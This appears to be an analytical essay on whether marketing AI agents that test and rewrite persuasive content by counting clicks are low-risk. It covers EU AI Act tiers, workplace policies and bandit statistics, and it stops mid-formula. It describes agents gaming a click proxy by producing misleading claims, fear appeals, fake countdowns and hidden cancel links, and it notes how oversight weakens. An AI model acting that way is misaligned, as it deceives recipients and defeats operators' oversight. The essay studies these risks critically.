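# Should AI agents that optimize their own persuasive content be classed as low-risk?

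## What is a self-optimizing persuasion loop?

A persuasion loop is a system that generates content, measures the audience's response and uses that response to choose or write the next piece. The content may be a headline, an advertisement, an email or a web page. Direct-mail firms ran such loops by hand, counting returned coupons, long before the internet. The loop becomes self-optimizing when software carries out every step, including the writing. That software is usually an AI agent, a program that is built around one or more AI models and can take actions, such as sending an email, as well as produce text.

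Companies already use agents for much of this work. *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026) reports that businesses use them to plan campaigns, analyze performance and create content. Neha Shah, who works in product marketing at the software company Salesforce, describes agents that can diagnose a weak campaign and independently generate new material for it. However, vendors have an interest in making their products sound autonomous, and some of these products still need a person's approval before anything is sent or published.

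### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a bicycle shop has 4,000 people on its mailing list and wants to sell lights before the clocks go back. The owner gives an agent the product, the price and the goal of getting clicks through to the product page. The agent writes twelve emails with different subject lines, sends each one to 100 randomly chosen subscribers, and counts the clicks after six hours. Eleven of the emails get between two and seven clicks. The twelfth, headed "Drivers can't see you", gets nine, and the agent sends it to the remaining 2,800 people. The following week, the agent adds that email to its own instructions as the example to beat and writes twelve more, most of which now mention drivers, darkness or being hit.

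The winner's click-through rate (CTR), meaning clicks divided by the number of times the content was shown, is 9 percent. This figure comes from an A/B test, an experiment that shows randomly chosen people different versions and compares their responses. Without random choice, a difference in clicks might only reflect a difference in people. Even with random choice, luck affects the results. If all twelve emails had a true CTR of 5 percent, the best of them would still get nine or more clicks slightly over half the time. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about the shop's customers, but it will still write next week's emails about drivers.

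These numbers are plausible. AGNT Labs' *Email A/B testing*, an undated developer's note, describes an agent that writes 12 to 20 variants, tries them on groups of 50 to 200 people, waits four to eight hours, drops the losers and sends the best to the full list, all "without human oversight". Run around the clock, the agent would write between 36 and 120 new texts a day. The note is useful as an illustration, but it is not evidence that the method works.

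The shop's owner could intervene in the campaign by putting limits in the brief, reading the twelve drafts before the test, reading the winner before it goes to everyone, deciding what the next round should copy, or switching the whole thing off. Commercial products often include some of these checks. According to HighLevel's help page *Email Campaign Agent (Beta)*, the agent asks whether the planned campaign looks correct, and the user then has to press a launch button. Klaviyo, an email marketing company, sells an agent that drafts whole campaigns. Its strategist Shane Mulcahy says in *Go from monotonous to autonomous with Marketing Agent* that understaffed teams "lightly edit" the drafts and use them as the starting point for their weekly campaigns.

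Here, "without oversight" means that no person reads the content before customers do. People still write the brief and can switch the agent off, and there may also be automatic checks. For example, Mulcahy says that Klaviyo's agent regenerates a draft if it detects an unverified discount or inconsistent product details.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and pull an emergency switch. The essay treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the bicycle shop could run the same model with the user in any of these roles.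 It also warns that people who approve many requests stop reading them, and that an agent can't always tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Changing a subject line, for example, hardly seems consequential enough for an agent to request approval.

The owner wanted to sell lights, but the agent counted clicks. Clicks are a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and is used in place of the real goal. There is usually a sound statistical reason for the substitution, which is that purchases are rare, so a test that counts them needs far more people to show a difference. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) gives this reason for training on click-through rate and says that it stands in for the rate at which people buy. Sales are also a proxy if the shop wants customers who come back.

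### Three designs

The shop's agent uses earlier results to write new text. Some other persuasion loops can't write text, and others change the model that writes it. These differences affect how a loop could arrive at content nobody asked for.

The simplest design is a fixed-menu bandit, an algorithm that keeps testing a fixed set of options, called arms, while sending more traffic to those that seem to do best. If the shop's owner gives a bandit five subject lines, it may well settle on the most misleading of the five, but it can't write a new one. *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) similarly distinguishes earlier advertising bandits, which choose from a pre-defined set of candidates, from its own system, which creates new ads by analyzing previous results.

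In the second kind of system, a prompted writer, a language model writes the versions to be tested. Meta has used one for its own emails and notifications, and *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The language model starts from an email that a person wrote and produces five alternatives. A separate model, trained on the results of earlier A/B tests, ranks them. The language model then uses the ranking to identify what the better emails have in common and writes five more. After many such runs in parallel, 50 emails, 10 written by people and 40 by the model, went out to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. A bandit algorithm shifted traffic toward the emails that were performing best. The best machine-written email had an open rate 45.1 percent higher than the best human-written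 one. The paper reports only engagement, because purchase data were too noisy and arrived too slowly.

The prompts in that experiment, which Lee and colleagues print in full, ask for text that will do better on the chosen metric, and none of them mentions accuracy. Nobody could have said in advance which email would win, and the one the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd out of 50. A supervisor who read the prompts, or even the model's predictions, would therefore have learned little about the text that most recipients would eventually see. Meta did have people review the candidate emails before launch. Without that review, and with each result feeding the next round of writing, the system would be the bicycle shop's agent on a very large scale.

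In both of these designs the language model itself stays as it was. A trained writer is different: the audience's response changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. AdLlama, the model that Jiang and colleagues built for Facebook advertisers, is the clearest commercial example. They collected past ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher CTR as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, which scores any piece of ad text for its likely appeal. They then adjusted the language model to maximize, on average,

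r − β · KL − α · length

where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and length is the length of the text; β and α set the size of the two penalties. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The drift penalty may preserve some of whatever honesty the starting model had, but only as a side effect of preserving everything else about it. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a CTR 6.7 percent higher than those who had a model trained to imitate good ads. The advertisers still chose which suggestions to run, and could edit them.

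A trained writer is probably the hardest of the three to inspect. The owner can read a fixed menu, and can at least read the past winners in a prompted writer's prompt and delete a bad one. But what a trained writer has learned from its audience is spread across billions of weights, and it affects the content the model writes for every advertiser who uses it.

### What can go wrong, in words that stay apart

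The most familiar bad outcome is clickbait, a headline or teaser that attracts clicks by exaggerating or withholding what the content delivers. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Unlike these terms, which describe a product, deception and manipulation describe what happens to a person, and they need more careful definition.

Deception means causing a false belief, whether by a false statement or a misleading true one. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, and it need not involve a false statement. Philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts the main accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls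 short of coercion. Each group explains some cases better than others. The trickery accounts, for example, have difficulty explaining nagging, which tricks nobody.

The definition used here is based on how the influence works and leaves out intention, which many of these accounts require. Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, says a manipulator offers reasons that he knows are bad. On that view a bandit algorithm could never manipulate anyone, because it doesn't judge reasons as good or bad. One could accept this and use another word for what the algorithm does, but a subscriber whom an email has frightened into buying is in the same position whether a copywriter planned the fright or an algorithm found it by trial and error.

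An alignment failure is a system pursuing its measured objective in ways its operator or users would reject if they saw them. For a persuasion loop, the users include the people who receive the content. The condition "if they saw them" matters most because the operator of a loop without oversight usually hasn't looked. By this definition, an advertisement is a failure only if people would object to its method once they understood it. Disliking the ad is not enough, since many people who are bored by an ad for bicycle lights have no objection to how it works.

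Suppose the shop's agent arrives at the headline "Most cyclists killed here last year were hit after dark", and local figures show that it's true. The encyclopedia's list of common manipulative tactics includes drawing someone's attention to a thing they fear and heightening the fear. Yet the same entry points out that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative, even when they tell the smoker nothing new. One way to distinguish such cases is a test the entry takes from Robert Noggle, which treats an emotion as faulty if it doesn't fit the situation. The fear fits a subscriber who commutes at night, but the email would influence one who rides on Sunday mornings through a misplaced fear, and the agent's click count doesn't distinguish between them.

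An invented product material is a plainer matter. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on the choices of simulated customers, and one of their examples is a sales pitch for a watch case. Before training, the model made no claim about what the case was made of. One training method produced the phrase "high-quality materials". Another, in which the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, produced "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description never mentions silicone. If the case is made of something else, buyers now hold a false belief, and that is deception; if it does happen to be silicone, the pitch was a lucky guess. El and Zou call it clear misrepresentation and place "high-quality materials" in a gray area. The buyer's judgment may be working perfectly well here, on a false premise. (On trickery accounts deception is itself a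 kind of manipulation. It's still useful to keep the words apart, because a fact-checker can catch the silicone and can't catch the fear.)

A false countdown timer in an email shows two hours left on a sale, then restarts when it reaches zero. It both misstates the deadline and rushes readers, who might have noticed the falsehood if they had thought for longer. The timer is also a dark pattern. If the owner asked for a timer that resets, the agent followed an order and the misconduct is the owner's. If the agent added it unasked because urgent emails had drawn more clicks, it is an alignment failure.

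The hard-to-find cancel button is the example that fits the definition used here least well. Suppose the shop sells a monthly maintenance plan, and an agent that redesigns web pages to keep members moves the cancel link to the bottom of a help page and makes it pale gray. Every word on the site is true. Some members may conclude that they can't cancel online, which would be deception, but others will know that they can and will give up looking. Those members' judgment is intact, but the page keeps them from acting on a decision they have already made. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure easily cover this case. The design is clearly a dark pattern, but the definition used here covers it only because it exploits limited patience and attention, and someone could reasonably object that this stretches "judgment" too far.

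### Two questions to keep apart

In each of these cases, whether the operator is likely to be punished depends on the law, on whether anyone complains, and on whether a regulator thinks a business as small as a bicycle shop is worth pursuing. Whether the system does what its operator and audience would accept is a separate question, which depends on the content and on what those people would say if they saw how the system worked.

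The two questions sometimes have the same answer. The silicone claim would horrify most shop owners if they found it in their own emails, and El and Zou argue that it could also breach Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices in the US. In other cases the answers differ. An email that leaves out the shop's postal address breaks CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, but doesn't mislead or pressure anybody. The headline about dead cyclists is true, so it carries little legal risk, but the owner might well be appalled to learn that a month of automatic testing had turned a friendly newsletter into a weekly scare. A risk tier, which sets how much oversight a system must have, could be based on either question. A tier based on the likelihood of punishment would count the missing address as a risk but not the frightening headline.

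## Why would anyone class these agents as low-risk?

"No legal risk" describes agents whose output is unlikely to get anyone punished. It is not an official category in the EU's AI Act, Stanford University's rules for AI agents, or the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, not by punishment, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Even so, the bicycle shop's agent would fall at or near the lowest risk level in several schemes, for reasons that differ between them.

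### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable. High-risk uses are those where a bad decision could seriously damage someone's life, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The main requirement for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, is to disclose that they are AI. Everything else is minimal risk.

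Marketing falls into the lowest risk tier because it doesn't fit any of the higher ones. Selling bicycle lights, for example, isn't on the high-risk list, and the Bundesnetzagentur lists personalised product suggestions, along with spam filters, as applications that face few or no rules. The remaining rules are the transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that supplies a text generator must put a machine-readable mark on its output. A company that retrains someone else's generator and puts it into service under its own name has the same duty, which could affect anyone running a trained writer. A business that just uses a generator has to label the text only if it publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It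 is exempt even then if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that product descriptions usually fall outside the labeling duty unless they make claims about health, safety or sustainability. That exception could matter to the shop, because an email about cyclists killed after dark makes a safety claim. Nobody read the email before it went out, so the shop couldn't rely on the exemption for human review. It's doubtful whether a sales email informs the public in the sense the Act intends, but if it does, a month of automatic testing would have moved the newsletter up a tier without anyone deciding to.

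### What Article 5(1)(a) bans

Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems, regardless of what they sell. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend that regulators read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

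The ban applies only if four conditions all hold. The shop meets the easiest one as soon as its owner switches on the agent, because the ban covers using an AI system as well as supplying one.

The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It says systems may learn to deceive "simply because this increases their performance for the task", which is close to a description of a persuasion loop going wrong. However, the Commission leaves out manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the supplier has taken suitable precautions. It is unclear whether this exception would cover a frightening subject line that the model may have written by chance, but that the agent sent to 2,800 people because it won a click test.

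The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. It has to impair their ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission borrows from consumer law here. A regulator doesn't need to prove that anyone changed their mind, only that the technique was likely to have that effect, usually on an average member of the audience. Accurate information can qualify if its presentation misleads, but a minor influence is not enough. The invented silicone in El and Zou's sales pitch might meet this condition for a buyer who cares about the material. A subject line that raises clicks from 5 to 9 percent probably wouldn't, because clicking doesn't commit the reader to anything.

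Most marketing escapes the ban because of its last condition, that the distorted behavior must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines list factors for judging the harm, including its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. A subscriber who buys a bicycle light out of misplaced fear loses only the price of the light, and still has the light. The guidelines are less clear about small harms to many people. They count scale and short-lived effects that recur often, but the effect on each individual should still be "material and significant". A loop that cost a million people two euros each would therefore probably escape the ban, even though the total loss is two million euros.

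There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behavior to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a fifth condition and describes the overall threshold as high. A loop that sold something more dangerous than bicycle lights could still meet it. The Forum cites one example from the guidelines in which an algorithm targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. That example falls under a related ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

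The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation more strictly than this outcome suggests. It describes persuasion as open about the system's objectives and as helping people evaluate accurate information. Few marketing emails disclose that software chose the subject line from twelve candidates by counting clicks. Yet the Commission accepts that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and it excludes manipulative systems from the ban if they are unlikely to do significant harm. The Act has no special tier for those systems, so a system that writes mildly manipulative newsletters can fall in the same minimal-risk tier as a spam filter. Other laws still apply, including EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

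The 2026 amendments did not change this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, and the law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that it neither suspended nor deferred the existing bans. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main relief was for high-risk systems, whose deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028. The regulation also softened a duty that applies even to minimal-risk agents. Businesses must now support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it.

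The amendments added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Union's explanation, a supplier breaks the rule if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, even if the supplier never intended it. A regulator could also ask what a click-driven email agent foreseeably produces, but under the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), it would still have to establish significant harm or its likelihood.

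### What workplaces let agents do alone

Most businesses will decide how closely to watch an agent long before a regulator takes an interest, and much of the advice they get comes from companies that sell marketing automation. *What Content Can Marketing AI Agents Create Independently?*, by the marketing consultancy Pedowitz Group, sorts the work by type of content. It recommends "Automate early" for ad headlines, social media captions and email subject lines, because they are quick to test and low-risk if the company has set policies for them. It leaves prices, legal text and comparisons with competitors to human reviewers until the agent has proved reliable.

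The consultancy recommends somewhat less freedom than the shop's agent has. Automatic checks examine claims and tone, low-risk content goes to a staging area before it is published, and a human performance team is responsible for A/B testing. But the consultancy also proposes giving an agent more autonomy based on its results, including how often reviewers approve its drafts, how much they edit them, and its click-through and conversion rates. If a subject line gets clicks by frightening people, those clicks would therefore count in favor of supervising the agent less.

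Manick Bhan, who runs the marketing software company Search Atlas, also sells automation but classifies risk differently. *AI Marketing Workflow Automation, Mapped by Risk* (Bhan, 2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and by how many customers or dollars they affect. An ad headline in a drafts folder belongs in the lowest tier, but it needs a person's approval before it enters a live campaign. Nobody can unsend an email to 2,800 people, so the shop's agent would probably need approval for every send.

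Bhan would let that requirement loosen over time. If reviewers approve more than about 95 percent of a workflow's output unedited for a quarter, it becomes a candidate for lighter checks. Basing autonomy on agreement with human judgment seems safer than rewarding clicks. But as Bhan partly acknowledges, a high approval rate could also mean that tired reviewers have stopped reading. His automatic triggers for extra review might not help either, because they respond to mentions of pricing, a named competitor or a legal claim, and the headline about dead cyclists contains none of these.

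Stanford's advice is nearly the opposite of the consultancy's. *Know Your Risks* tells staff to require human approval for publishing and external communications. It suggests "no external emails without approval" as a test an agent should pass, which the shop's agent would fail with its first batch of 100. Stanford describes its low tier as internal, read-only systems whose effects are easy to reverse, and lists AI-generated text as moderate risk.

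Stanford built its scheme around sensitive data, since a university with patients' and students' records has more to lose than a bicycle shop. It also considers legal exposure. Low-risk systems are not supposed to affect "legal or compliance outcomes", and Stanford names "Reputational, legal, and regulatory exposure" as the primary risk for agents that deal with outsiders. This is as close as any of these schemes comes to a "no legal risk" tier. But legal exposure is only one of several criteria, and an agent that wrote harmless, lawful emails to the public would still need someone's approval.

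These schemes differ partly in what they treat as making an agent risky. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, from agency, its capacity to act on its intentions, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The shop's agent is similar. It can send emails and count clicks but can't access the bank account or the customer records, so a scheme based mainly on tools and data will rate it as low-risk.

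### What AI developers count as a severe risk

The large AI developers have their own frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Under these frameworks, they assess a model's capabilities regardless of who will use it, and they look for catastrophic risks.

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision. Under the revised version, a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its published rules for how models should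 behave, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion. However, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that the policy associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk.

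The difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind matters less in Europe, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation.

A shop's marketing emails would fall far below any of these thresholds, so OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is weak evidence that they are safe. A framework that covers only mass casualties and enormous losses also leaves out most crimes. Google DeepMind's decision to start tracking manipulation is equally weak evidence that the emails are dangerous.

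### The case for the lowest tier

Someone who wanted to defend low-risk status for the shop's agent could still assemble a respectable argument:

1. Each change the agent makes is small, and the operator can easily reverse it.
2. Persuasion is an ordinary part of commerce.
3. Content that misleads or annoys people loses its audience.
4. Existing law catches the bad content that survives.
5. Developers train AI models to be honest, so the models seldom write such content in the first place.

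If all this is true, a person who approved every subject line would do a lot of work to prevent very little harm. Someone defending the low-risk label doesn't need every premise to hold completely. If models rarely write anything misleading, for example, slow regulation matters less. But some premises depend on others. Legal enforcement mostly begins after someone complains, so it is an adequate safeguard only if the harm done in the meantime is small or reversible.

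The owner can delete a subject line in seconds, but its effects may remain. Evidence that customers kept a false belief after a correction, or couldn't get their money back, would count against the first premise. So would evidence that small changes add up. At the pace in AGNT Labs' note, an agent writes more than a thousand texts a month, and a reviewer who compared each one with the one before it might never find a reason to object. Comparing the first week's emails with those from six months later would be more informative. If the owner would have rejected the later emails at the start, the fact that they changed gradually is little reassurance.

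Persuasion is an ordinary part of commerce, and if a copywriter may test frightening headlines without a permit, it isn't obvious why software should need one. Agents should be compared with real copywriters, who also have targets to meet and sometimes mislead people. The case for treating the two alike would be weaker if there were evidence that agents use deceptive or manipulative techniques more often than people doing the same job, or find techniques that people would refuse to use. A much larger volume of the same content might also matter, even if no single email was worse than a human's.

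The claim that bad content loses its audience depends on what the agent measures and for how long. Readers who feel cheated may unsubscribe, demand refunds or shop elsewhere, but an agent that counts clicks for six hours will detect almost none of this. Experiments in which misleading content kept its advantage over months, even after counting refunds and cancellations, would be strong evidence against the claim. Evidence that readers leave only after the agent has copied the winning formula into hundreds of later emails would also weaken it, though less. Some readers never find out that an email misled them, so they have no reason to leave.

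The law catches the rest only if it covers the content, someone notices, and an authority acts. It may not cover the frightening headline, because the headline is true, and no one may notice the silicone claim, because a buyer who never checks the material won't complain. Evidence against the premise would include harmful practices that no existing law covers, or a large gap between how often companies break the law and how often regulators act. The EU's Digital Fairness Act initiative, which concerns manipulative design among other things, suggests that at least some policymakers see such a gap.

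Honesty training is the newest of these defenses. To test it, researchers could give a well-trained model a click target, tell it to be truthful, and count the false or misleading claims it makes in each round. A rising count would be evidence against the premise, particularly if the model had accurate product information throughout. The defense also depends on what developers mean by honesty. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models holds Claude to high standards in its sincere assertions, but it doesn't treat persuasive writing that a user has requested as lying. A model could meet that standard in every conversation with the shop's owner and still write a one-sided email to the shop's customers.

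## How can counting clicks lead an agent to misleading content?

An agent can end up with misleading content even if nobody asks for it and the model writing the drafts rarely produces any. A few misleading drafts are enough if the agent's measure ranks them above the accurate ones.

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent also buys ads on a regional news site, where it is testing two headlines. "Bike lights, 20 percent off this week" is accurate. "New rules for bike lights: is yours legal?" links to a page where readers learn only some way down that the rules haven't changed. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A click counts as regretted if the reader would not have made it had they known what was on the page, and as satisfied otherwise.

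| | Accurate headline | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of clicks regretted | 5% | 50% |
| Clicks per million views | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Regretted clicks per million views | 700 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied clicks per million views | 13,300 | 10,000 |

An agent that counts clicks will rate the misleading headline higher because it gets 6,000 more of them. The agent does not record that the headline gets 9,300 more regretted clicks and 3,300 fewer satisfied ones.

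The agent needs a fair amount of traffic to tell the two headlines apart. A standard formula for the number of views that each one needs is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two CTRs. The constant 7.85 gives the test 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. In other words, the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and will report a difference that doesn't exist one time in twenty. For CTRs of 1.4 and 2.0 percent, n is about 7,300. A busy news site could supply that many views in a morning, but the shop's list of 4,000 subscribers is too small.

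### How a bandit finds the winner

An A/B test gives the losing headline as many views as the winner until the test ends. Yahoo used to run these tests during the first hour after publishing an article, which accounted for 24 percent of all views. In *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) present a bandit algorithm that instead shifts traffic toward the better headlines every five minutes. In simulations based on Yahoo's traffic, it got 3.69 percent more clicks.

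A bandit has to divide its traffic between exploitation, which means showing the option that looks best so far, and exploration, which means showing other options to learn more about them. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains what happens without exploration. Suppose three options succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and the algorithm starts by assuming 50 percent for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above 50 percent and eventually settles near 70, so it never tries the other two.

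The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, avoids this by giving a bonus to options it knows little about. In the version that Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, use for headlines, the algorithm always shows the headline with the highest score, where

score of headline k = mₖ + α √(ln t / nₖ)

Here mₖ is the headline's observed CTR, nₖ is the number of times the algorithm has shown it, t is the number of views of all headlines so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant α sets the size of the bonus. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the error in the observed average very probably won't exceed the bonus. The rule therefore scores each headline by the highest CTR it could plausibly have.

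Suppose that after 2,000 views the accurate headline has 18 clicks from 1,200 views, and the misleading one, through bad luck, has only 11 from 800. The accurate headline leads, with an observed CTR of 1.50 percent against 1.38 percent. But with α at 0.1, their exploration bonuses are 0.80 and 0.97 percentage points, which bring their scores to 2.30 and 2.35, so the algorithm shows the misleading headline next. Exploration helps the misleading headline recover from an unlucky start, as it would any option with a high true CTR.

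Thompson sampling explores by chance instead. For each headline, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the CTRs it might have:

θₖ ~ Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + views without a click)

where θₖ is the unknown true CTR of headline k. Before any views, this is Beta(1, 1), which treats every CTR from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each click raises the first number by one, and each view without a click raises the second. Whenever a reader arrives, the algorithm draws one random value of θₖ for each headline and shows the headline with the highest draw. With the counts above, the misleading headline would win about 43 percent of the draws. Once both headlines had received 7,300 views, and clicks in line with their true CTRs, it would win more than 99 percent.

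According to Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials. A doctor who counts recoveries is measuring something close to what the patient wants. The same algorithm would work just as well for the shop's agent, but a click is a much poorer measure of what the reader wants.

Researchers judge bandits by their "regret", the reward they lose compared with showing the best option every time. The term doesn't refer to users regretting their clicks. In the example, each view of the accurate headline adds 0.006 clicks to the algorithm's regret, so a better algorithm abandons that headline sooner. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the usual comparison, in which regret over T views grows in proportion to T^(2/3) for a simple rule that explores at random, but only √T for UCB. Over a million views, ignoring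 constants, the simple rule loses 10,000 clicks and UCB loses 1,000.

### What a different count would choose

If the agent counted only satisfied clicks, the accurate headline would win by 1.33 percent to 1.0 percent. A more general approach is to subtract a penalty, λ, for each regretted click:

value per view = CTR × (1 − λ × share of clicks regretted)

The two headlines have equal value when 1.4(1 − 0.05λ) = 2.0(1 − 0.5λ), which gives a λ of about 0.65. With any larger penalty, the accurate headline is worth more. The shop's owner therefore has reason to prefer it even if they think a regretted click cancels only about two-thirds of the value of an ordinary click.

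Collecting this information is harder than choosing the penalty. The difference in satisfied clicks is smaller than the difference in clicks, so by the same formula each headline would need about 16,600 views instead of 7,300. The agent would also have to wait for readers to show regret, perhaps by leaving the page at once or asking for a refund, and many never would. If it detected only half of the regretted clicks, it would score the accurate headline at 1.37 percent and the misleading one at 1.5 percent, and would choose the misleading one even though its metric looks right. In this example, an agent that counts every click without a sign of regret as satisfied has to detect about 65 percent of regretted clicks to choose the accurate headline.

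### Selection among generated drafts

Some clickbait does involve intent. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models a platform on which vendors choose how clickable to make their own listings. The vendors want as many clicks as possible, while the platform also wants each listing to match its description. The platform can do badly even if it knows the true value of every listing, because the vendor with the best listing can exaggerate and still get recommended. The paper's solution is an algorithm that drops vendors who exaggerate too much.

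Ordinary bandit arms have no such motives. A headline doesn't choose its CTR, and a bandit that shows a misleading headline has only compared numbers. The model that wrote the headline needn't have intended anything either, since a model that writes many drafts will write some bad ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability that at least one of n outputs shows some unwanted behavior as

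1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability for output i. If each draft independently has a 2 percent chance of being misleading, the chance of at least one is 33 percent in 20 drafts and 87 percent in 100. An owner who read ten drafts before switching the agent on would have an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues warn about this problem in safety testing generally, because a test of a few hundred or a few thousand requests can miss failures that appear once a model handles billions.

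Drafts from the same model aren't independent, though. Misleading ones may cluster in certain campaigns, such as those for products with little to recommend them. If one campaign in ten produced misleading drafts 20 percent of the time and the others never did, the average would still be 2 percent, but the chance of finding at least one in 20 drafts from a randomly chosen campaign would fall from 33 percent to about 10 percent. Twenty drafts from an affected campaign would almost always include a misleading one, but an owner who checked a different campaign would not see it.

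A misleading draft also has to get the most clicks in its test. Suppose an agent tests 19 accurate drafts, each with a true CTR of 1.4 percent, and one misleading draft with a true CTR of 2.0 percent. If 200 people see each draft, the misleading one will come first only about one time in six, though that is more than three times as often as if all 20 drafts had the same CTR. With 7,300 views each, it will come first well over 90 percent of the time. Noise therefore gives small senders some accidental protection, and an agent with more traffic and better statistics will choose the misleading draft more reliably.

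The protection weakens if the agent uses each winner as a model for the next round. Suppose a misleading winner raises the share of misleading drafts from 2 percent to 10. The chance of getting at least one misleading draft in the next 20 is then 88 percent. An accurate winner could just as well lower the share. Copying therefore makes later rounds depend on early ones, and a few lucky clicks in the first week could determine what the agent writes for months.

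Generating more drafts also makes the search more exploratory. In *TextBO*, one language model proposes edits and another predicts which will do best. The paper includes a proof that picking the best of N edits behaves much like upper confidence bound (UCB), a search method that gives a bonus to options with uncertain results. This exploration bonus grows in proportion to √(ln N), so going from 10 edits to 100 increases it by about 40 percent. *TextBO* reports tests on simulated customers and presents the added exploration as an advantage, since it finds good ads with fewer expensive trials. But the proof applies equally whether an ad scores well because it is clear or because it is misleading.

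### Training on clicks

A trained writer doesn't need to wait for a misleading draft to turn up, because training makes such drafts more common. For an objective like AdLlama's, which weighs predicted appeal against drift from the starting model, the ideal result has a simple formula:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here y is a possible text, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model, or reference policy, would write it, and π*(y) is the probability that the ideally trained model would. r(y) is the reward for the text, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". AdLlama's separate length penalty can count as part of r.

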